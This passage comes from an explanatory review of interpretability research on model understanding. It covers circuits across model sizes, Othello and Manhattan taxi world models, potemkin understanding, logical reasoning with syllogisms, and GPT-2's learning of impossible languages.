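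The bottleneck might also exist simply because every later layer depends on the output of the first. Damage to the first layer could disrupt many abilities at once, even if that layer does nothing specific to recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for indirect objects was also in the first layer, which fits this explanation. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they do not rule it out.

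Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Isolating the effect of attention design would take pairs of models that differ in nothing else. The results give good reason not to assume that a circuit's spread in GPT-2 or Pythia predicts its spread in a current model, but they do not establish why the spread differs.

### Neurons for who did what

A component can also lose importance as models grow. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event, such as the dog's role as agent in "The dog took a long walk in the park". They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and found neurons whose activity separated agents, times and other roles. They then disabled the neurons for one role, trained the model to answer questions about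 roles and scored its answers from 0 to 100. They ran a similar test on GPT-2 and Pythia, but did not train those models further after disabling the neurons.

| Model | Change in score on agents without "agent" neurons | Change in score on times without "time" neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
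| Own model, 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | Not reported |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | Not reported |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

In the researchers' own models, the agent neurons helped the two smaller ones and hindered the two larger ones. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because each figure comes from a single training run and the largest model scored only 9.6 on agents before its agent neurons were disabled. The GPT-2 and Pythia figures are averages over five runs, and disabling random neurons in those models had almost no effect. In these two families, the importance of the agent neurons fades to about zero as the models get larger but does not clearly reverse.

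There is no single model size at which agent neurons become less important. GPT-2 depends heavily on them at 124 million parameters, while Pythia depends on them very little at 160 million. The time neurons became more important in the larger GPT-2, so we also can't conclude that neurons for roles generally matter less in larger models. A researcher who found agent neurons in the smallest Pythia could not assume that they have the same function in a Pythia six times as large.

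### Moving features between models

The earlier steering experiments used linear maps to move single directions from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole collections of features. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activity from features, much like the one Anthropic's team trained for Haiku. Training one for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues trained it on a smaller model in the same family and used fitted maps to transfer it to the larger one.

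Training an autoencoder for the 160-million-parameter Pythia took 30% to 50% less computation when it started from the 70-million-parameter model's autoencoder instead of from scratch. The saving is possible only because the two models represent many of the same things in a similar way.

Without further training, the transfer worked much less well. The autoencoder failed to explain 21% of the activity in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 42% in the 9-billion one. This is partly because the small model's activity has fewer dimensions and a linear map cannot add any, so the transferred features cover only part of the larger model's space.

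The team also joined the first half of the smallest GPT-2 to the second half of the next size up. The combined model had a prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the larger one. The larger model's later layers could use the small model's activity, but they could not make up for what was missing from it.

Features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language worked after transfer for some languages but poorly for others, and the results were better for more common languages. Chen, Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a small model is a better source for features of grammar than for features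 of specialised subjects, where questions about understanding often matter most.

### Several circuits for one task

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if a single model contains several circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete indirect-object sentences with every other connection switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time. These two circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

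The circuits found in 20 searches used 7,382 connections in total. Only 11 appeared in every circuit, though that is far more than chance would produce. Using those 11 alone, GPT-2 got over 90% of the sentences right. The team reduced them to a chain of three, which still gave 86.7% accuracy. With the rest of GPT-2 intact, removing any one of the three made almost no difference, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

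Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has no indispensable core for this task. Their evidence clearly shows that no single connection is indispensable, but it is less clear whether the three together are. Removing all three from the existing circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. A new search that excluded all three found no circuit that scored above 80%. They found good circuits without the core only after splitting the sentences into two groups, by whether the right name came first or second. Within either group, a circuit could succeed by always copying the name in that position, so it would not have to do the original task of working out who is giving and who is receiving.

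The chain of three may not follow the original algorithm either. It passes through a head that other researchers have identified as a copy-suppression head. If that head lowers a name's probability each time the name occurs, "John" loses more than "Mary" because it occurs more often. That could be enough to pass the test, which requires only that "Mary" be more probable than "John". So circuits that pass the same test may use different methods, some much cruder than others.

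Circuits can also look different and still compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, as induction heads do, from Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers varied how common the tokens were and found different circuits for rare and common ones. But circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, and the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference.

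This is probably because these models contain redundant connections. The search removes connections one by one, and when either of two connections would be enough, a small change in the input can determine which one stays. A difference between two extracted circuits may therefore come from the search rather than the model.

Two searches of GPT-2 alone can return circuits that overlap by only 4%, so GPT-2 and a larger model may work in the same way even if the circuits extracted from them look different. If the circuits look alike, the larger model may also contain others that the search did not return. A fair comparison requires searching each model repeatedly to measure how much the extracted circuits vary within one model before interpreting a difference between the two.

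The result also depends on the unit of comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within the same model. In a Gemma 2 model, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical when compared by whole components. But when compared by individual neurons, circuits for different tasks barely overlapped in any model, except those for two closely related tests. A small and a large model could therefore use the same heads even if there are large differences inside those heads.

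Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all contain attention heads that detect the repeated name, pass that information on and copy the other name. These heads account for much of the models' performance on the indirect-object task. However, the heads may be connected differently in each model, and other mechanisms may also help produce the answer, so it is too strong to say that the same circuit transfers from small models to large ones.

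Queloz and Beckmann describe a "localisation fallacy", in which someone finds sound circuitry for a task, sees that it is inactive in other cases, and infers that the model does not understand those cases. The inference fails if other sound circuitry can handle those cases. A large model that does not use a small model's circuit may therefore still understand the task. GPT-2 itself has backup heads that copy "Mary" when researchers suppress one of its usual name movers.

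## Street maps and rhyme schemes as evidence against understanding

A wrong answer seems to be better evidence against understanding than an inactive circuit is. Researchers have inferred a lack of understanding from two kinds of failure. Models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan gave almost perfect directions until they were forced off their routes, and large chatbots defined terms correctly but misapplied them. But a second team examined one of the taxi models and found an accurate map inside it.

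### The board inside Othello-GPT

The taxi experiment builds on Othello-GPT, which became the standard example of a world model in a small transformer. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 25 million parameters on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, and nothing about the board or the rules.

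In new games, the network's top-ranked next move broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network, it still broke the rules only 0.02% of the time in unseen games.

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the model by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. Their best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. They then altered the activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the representation.

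Linear probes did badly, with error rates above 20%, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported linear representations in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to larger models. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

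### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. In a version of Connect Four where each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full, a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Yet the program would contain no information about the board.

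They tested models on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and compass directions for the turns between them. One model, with 89 million parameters, trained on shortest paths. Two others used the largest GPT-2 design, with 1.5 billion parameters. One trained on shortest paths with simulated traffic ("noisy" paths) and the other on random walks.

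Vafa and colleagues proposed two measures, compression and distinction. Compression tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, since any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. Distinction tests whether the model separates the continuations that are legal after only one of two routes that end in different situations. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

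| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
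| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The team then reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

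The comparison with random errors shows that the model's mistakes follow a pattern, but a bad map is not the only possible cause. A driver with a perfect map will also try to turn into streets that do not exist if she is wrong about which corner she has reached.

### An accurate map and an unreliable position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model has roughly this problem. They averaged its activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

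To check that the model uses these directions, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual position and added the direction for another corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led from the new corner to the destination. When they used the directions of random intersections instead, it did so in 8%. To test whether the model also represents streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn and measured which other intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 77% of the streets tested. The model also tracks the bearing of its destination. Without that information, its turns stayed legal but it rarely reached distant destinations.

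The model goes wrong because it packs more than 4,500 intersections into a space of mostly 244 dimensions. The directions overlap, so activity for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true intersection is usually the strongest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, which is true of 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test rides. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model takes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Forced detours lead to the same situation, because the turn the model ranks lowest nearly always points away from the destination.

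Compression scores are low for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same corner. The errors came later, on the way to the destination. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model still almost always placed both routes correctly. The measure therefore detects a real weakness on long rides, but a low score does not mean that the model has confused the two starting points.

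Adding the correct position to the model's activity after every move reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success under detours rose from 63% to 72% (it was 51% on the original version of the test), and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position is a large part of the model's problem. It may not be the whole problem, since more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, but some of those failures may remain because adding one direction at one layer is too crude a repair.

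The new diagnosis does not apply to the other two models. By the same method, only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy-path model had reliable directions, and changing those directions to move the taxi seldom worked. The probes in the table could read the position from these models, but the models do not seem to use an accurate map, so the original verdict on them still looks right.

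Size does not explain the difference. A narrower random-walk model, with roughly 85 million parameters, had an equally accurate map and succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides, more than the model with 1.5 billion. The training routes mattered more, and Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello. The network trained on random games scored well on both of their measures, while the one trained on championship games scored poorly and failed as soon as they forced it off its preferred moves. Random data may teach the structure better because they cover unusual positions. But the random datasets were also much larger (91 million random walks against 2.9 million shortest paths, and 20 million random games against about 140,000 championship games), so the benefit could come from quantity as well as variety.

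### Potemkin understanding

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of gap to argue generally against testing models with exams written for people. Such exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model that answers a keystone correctly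 but still misinterprets the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages in the story about Grigory Potemkin and Catherine the Great.

In the paper's leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

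To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They were also asked to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, or editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly.

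| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the paper doubles the error rate in that column so that a score of 1 equals chance. The overall figure of 0.55 means the models misclassified about 27% of examples. A critical post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three columns to undo the doubling, but the paper describes only the classification figures as doubled.

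The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be proof of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, and the rhyme is a convincing one. But without a measured rate for people, the table cannot show how much wider the gap between defining a concept and applying it is in models.

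The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to say whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so size cannot explain the differences between them. Further training made R1 contradict itself less often than V3 and classify slightly better, but R1 was no better at generating examples and was much worse at editing them.

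The figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they cannot show whether the gap persists in today's frontier models. No one appears to have rerun these tests on models released in 2026. The study also did not compare different sizes of the same model.

### How sound circuitry can fail to show

Queloz and Beckmann think potemkin understanding may often be real understanding that does not control the output. They describe four ways a model can contain sound circuitry for a task, in the sense defined earlier, and still answer wrongly.

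The circuitry may stay inactive, as when a suffix added to a dangerous request keeps a model's refusal mechanism from switching on. It may be active but misapplied, as when the taxi model uses its map but picks the wrong corner. Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it, as in the models that failed to balance parentheses. Or the model may have too little computation to use it fully before answering.

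Any of these could explain the failed rhyme. The second and fourth lines of the poem end in "frost" and "lost", which have the same vowel as "soft", so a tendency to echo the nearest rhyme may have overridden the ABAB rule. This is only a guess, and GPT-4o might instead lack reliable circuitry for writing to a rhyme scheme. Queloz and Beckmann accept that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right.

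### Logic against plausibility

Their main example of circuitry being overridden comes from syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, but early attention heads make B more likely because it followed "All A are" the first time. Induction heads then detect that B has occurred twice, a later head makes it less likely, and other heads carry C to the final position. The circuit corrects an initial mistake rather than applying a general rule of logic. The indirect-object circuit also works by suppressing a repeated word.

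When the terms were letters, the circuit restored the model's full performance with every other attention head switched off. It also did well with true premises about the world. With false premises, such as "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but could not match the full model on its own. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying knowledge of the world contaminate the reasoning.

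That result does not fit the idea of outvoting very well. If the other heads had been outvoting the circuit, the circuit should have done at least as well without them. It did worse, so some of those heads were probably helping. The circuit is also less general than a logical rule. Across 15 valid forms of syllogism, the model scored above 60% on only four, and 4% on the worst.

Similar suppression appeared in the other sizes of GPT-2, in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The two smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern, and Qwen2.5 suppressed the repeated term at a different position. In larger GPT-2 models, the heads contributed in more complex ways. The largest GPT-2 model was less accurate with letters but more accurate with words, which Kim and colleagues suggest may reflect a stronger influence of world knowledge.

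In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of outvoting, although they did not trace a circuit. They asked models to judge whether syllogisms with plausible or implausible content were valid. One valid but implausible example is "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." They then steered the models with a vector, the average difference between activity that led to correct answers and activity that led to answers biased by content. In the table, the content effect measures how strongly plausibility influenced the answers, so lower is better.

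| Model | Accuracy | Content effect | Accuracy when steered | Content effect when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 58.2% | 44.0 | 73.6% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.8% | 17.5 | No gain | No gain |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 78.3% | 30.8 | 85.1% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 73.3% | 32.4 | 74.1% | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 85.0% | 8.5 | 83.3% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 75.7% | 14.4 | 77.8% | 12.9 |
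| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.3% | 7.1 | No gain | No gain |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.9% | 5.4 | 89.9% | 1.0 |

Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models were more accurate and less influenced by plausibility. The Llama models did not follow this pattern, since plausibility influenced the 8-billion-parameter model more than the 3-billion-parameter one.

Part of the gain from steering may come from making a model more or less inclined to answer "valid", because reversing the vector shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A second method is more informative. For each new argument, it found the labelled examples that had produced the most similar activity in the model, and steered toward the answer that was right for most of them. This raised accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points and reduced the bias in models that the fixed vector had not helped. The method needs labelled examples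 to interpret the activity, but it could work only if the activity contained information about validity that the model had not used in its own answers.

People make the same kind of mistake. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that plausibility strongly affects how both people and models judge syllogisms, yet few would infer from this that people understand no logic. Researchers were still working on the problem in February 2026, when *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposed another way to steer models away from it.

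### Reliability and hidden competence

All these failures matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, whatever caused them. A navigation program that breaks down at detours is poor even if it contains a perfect map, and a chatbot's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it will apply the concept correctly. Queloz and Beckmann agree that what a model explains and what it does can differ, as when Claude incorrectly described how it adds. But they object to calling the understanding an illusion, because GPT-4o did explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that the words did not rhyme.

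However, their argument could be used to explain away any error, by claiming that the model has sound circuitry that did not affect its output. To support that explanation for a given error, researchers have to find the circuitry, restore its influence and see the errors decrease. The random-walk taxi model passes this test for most illegal turns but only partly for detours. The syllogism experiments provide weaker support, because steering improved the answers without identifying the circuitry responsible. Nobody has run such a test on the failed rhyme.

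The explanations also lead to different repairs, because a model without a map has to learn one, while a model that loses its place needs practice in the situations where that happens. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the taxi model on long rides that are still far from their destination. If it still failed at detours after that, losing its place would probably not be its only problem.

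## Impossible languages and a claim about large models tested on GPT-2

In the taxi and rhyme experiments, researchers took errors as evidence that models lacked understanding. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull instead pointed to what models learn too easily. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in March 2023, they wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". A humanly impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the ordinary way, such as one that marks a verb as plural by adding a sign exactly four words later. The best-known test of this claim used the smallest GPT-2 model, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters.

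### Why learning too much would count against a model

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children learn languages quickly because they have an innate universal grammar, which limits the kinds of language they can acquire. On his theory, a learner without such limits would lack what explains human language. He and his co-authors extend the point to thought in general, arguing that intelligence includes working out what could not be the case, and that a program able to absorb any pattern merely memorises. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) remarks that this objection sounds contradictory at first, since it treats language models as irrelevant to linguistics for learning too well.

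If models did learn possible and impossible languages equally well, that would be good evidence that they do not learn as people do, but weaker evidence that they do not understand. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands English grammar if sound circuitry for that grammar produces the model's English sentences. Being able to learn backward English too would not remove that circuitry.

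The article linked to a single experiment, in which Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on altered languages. So the claim about ChatGPT was itself an inference from small models of a different design.

### One sentence in eight impossible languages

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made each impossible language by applying a rule to every sentence in a collection of English text. The table shows what their rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens ("books", "he" and "lf"), and most of the rules move tokens, so parts of a word can end up far apart.

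| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, new for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Fixed shuffle within groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal after a randomly placed R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
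| Full reversal, with the same R | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Verb marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

In the last two languages, S replaces the ending of "cleans" and marks a singular verb, while P marks a plural one. Each group of languages has a control close to English. The control for the verb-marker languages puts S or P directly after the verb. Anyone who knew the rule could turn each of these languages back into English, except the one with random shuffles.

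### GPT-2's results

Kallini and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language, each time from a different random starting point. The text came from BabyLM, a collection that resembles the language an English-speaking child encounters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

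The controls had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within small groups. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the languages with displaced markers differed only slightly from theirs.

Because those last differences were so small, Kallini and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to a marker in the right place. The probability was highest when the marker directly followed the verb, and higher when it came four tokens later than when it came four words later. They then copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, to see where the model kept the information that determines the marker. All three models passed this information from the subject to the position just before the marker, so GPT-2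 could learn a counting rule by much the same mechanism as the natural rule. The control model, which was trained on the natural rule, learned to do this earlier.

The researchers concluded that their results strongly challenge Chomsky's claim. The researchers also suggest that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together, a property called information locality.

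Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that such programs are unlimited "by design" in what they can learn. This claim covers every program of this design, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. But to conclude that ChatGPT also learns English more easily than impossible languages, we would need the premise behind any general denial, that large models share the cause of the small model's difficulty.

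### Objections at GPT-2's own size

Bowers and Mitchell object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the hardest languages were hard for reasons unrelated to universal grammar. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and a shuffle that depends on sentence length amounts to a different random language for each length. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the GPT-2 study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every variant was harder than English. They add that people might fail the same test, since volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether a small difference in perplexity matters.

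*Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (Hunter, 2024) identifies a different problem with the counting languages. Linguists say that human grammars place words by reference to phrases and never by counting. But the control puts the marker next to the verb, so the experiment compares a distant marker with an adjacent one. A fairer control would also move the marker away from the verb, for instance to the end of the verb's object. "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" follows this rule, while "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" follows the counting rule. If GPT-2 learned both equally well, that would suggest it prefers short distances rather than rules based on phrases.

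Studies of other languages have given mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained the same GPT-2 design on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. Each real language had lower perplexity than all its own impossible versions, except Italian, which had about the same perplexity as a version with neighbouring tokens swapped. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. Perplexity therefore cannot serve as a general test of whether a language is humanly possible.

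*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, the fully reversed version was easier. The study treated whole words as tokens and used a different training schedule, which may explain why it disagrees with the earlier result. If so, the earlier result is less robust than it looked. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 learned natural language better than two impossible versions, but it trained only one model on each.

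Perplexity at the end of training may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) invented languages of six symbols in which the nearest symbols don't help predict the next one. GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible prediction error in all of them. It took longer to do so than in matched local languages, and the delay generally grew with the distance between related symbols. One language can therefore be harder for a model than another even if the model eventually learns both equally well.

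### The perplexity gap in larger models

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, extended the experiment to models with up to 14 billion parameters, comparing GPT-2 with two sizes of Llama 3.2 and five of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned the larger models on altered versions of BabyLM, using about 10 million words, instead of training them from scratch. The Llama models had already trained on about 9 trillion tokens and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion.

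Their measure is the perplexity gap, the percentage by which perplexity on an impossible language exceeds perplexity on its control. For GPT-2, perplexity was 23.24 on English and 30.28 on the language that puts every other token first, a gap of 30.3%. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two figures were 4.58 and 5.36, a gap of 17.0%.

| Rule | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
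|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words later | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable. For the reversible languages, every gap is smaller in the largest model than in GPT-2, and full reversal gave the Llama models slightly lower perplexity than their control. But the number of parameters explains little of this. The gap for the displaced marker is 14.5% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 2.2% in a Qwen model with half as many. The gap for the fixed shuffle stays at about 22% in Qwen models from 0.5 billion to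 7 billion parameters and falls only at 14 billion, so the trend among Qwen models depends heavily on one model.

The percentages are also hard to compare between families. Even someone who knew which eight different tokens a sentence contained would have a perplexity of 3.8 when guessing their random order. The largest Qwen scored 3.44 on randomly shuffled text without being told the tokens. The averages therefore probably include very short sentences or tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding that fills out short inputs. Either would shrink the gaps, perhaps by different amounts in different families.

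The larger change is in what the models had learned beforehand. Kallini and colleagues asked whether an untrained network can learn an impossible language as its first language. A fine-tuned Qwen has already learned English and only has to learn how the new language rearranges it. English speakers learn Pig Latin in much the same way, and few people would take their fluency as proof that they lack a universal grammar.

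Experiments that trained models from scratch at several sizes had different results, though the models were smaller. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained models of 5 million to 405 million parameters on ordinary and reversed text. At the largest size, reversal raised prediction error from 2.88 to 2.902 in English and from 2.788 to 2.862 in French, or perplexity gaps of 2.2% and 7.7%. The difference was much smaller in the smallest models. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 designs with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters on neuroscience papers. The advantage of forward over backward text again widened slightly with size, and text in a fixed scrambled order remained far harder at all three sizes. The gap therefore does not narrow in this range when only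 the number of parameters changes.

### From structure to meaning

Jia and colleagues explain their result by proposing that small models depend on word order, while large ones recover a sentence's meaning despite a strange order. They sort languages into three levels of "semantic coherence", which is how easily a language's structure conveys meaning. Ordinary English keeps both its grammar and its meaning. Reversible languages lose the grammar but keep the meaning, because a model could work out the original sentence. Random shuffles lose both, which would explain why their gap does not shrink.

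In practice, this scale records only whether a rule is reversible. It puts full reversal, where GPT-2's gap is 1.1%, on the same level as the fixed shuffle, where the gap is 58.3%, so it cannot explain why some reversible languages are so much harder than others.

For more direct evidence, the team disabled parts of one layer at a time, or added noise to them, and measured how much perplexity rose. It rose less in larger models, and noise did more damage in the lower layers, which earlier studies had associated with grammar. But a large model has more layers, so losing one should matter less, and its perplexity is much lower to begin with. Disabling upper layers generally did more harm than disabling lower ones, which the team took as a sign that meaning matters more. This pattern reversed in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, where the shift to meaning should be clearest.

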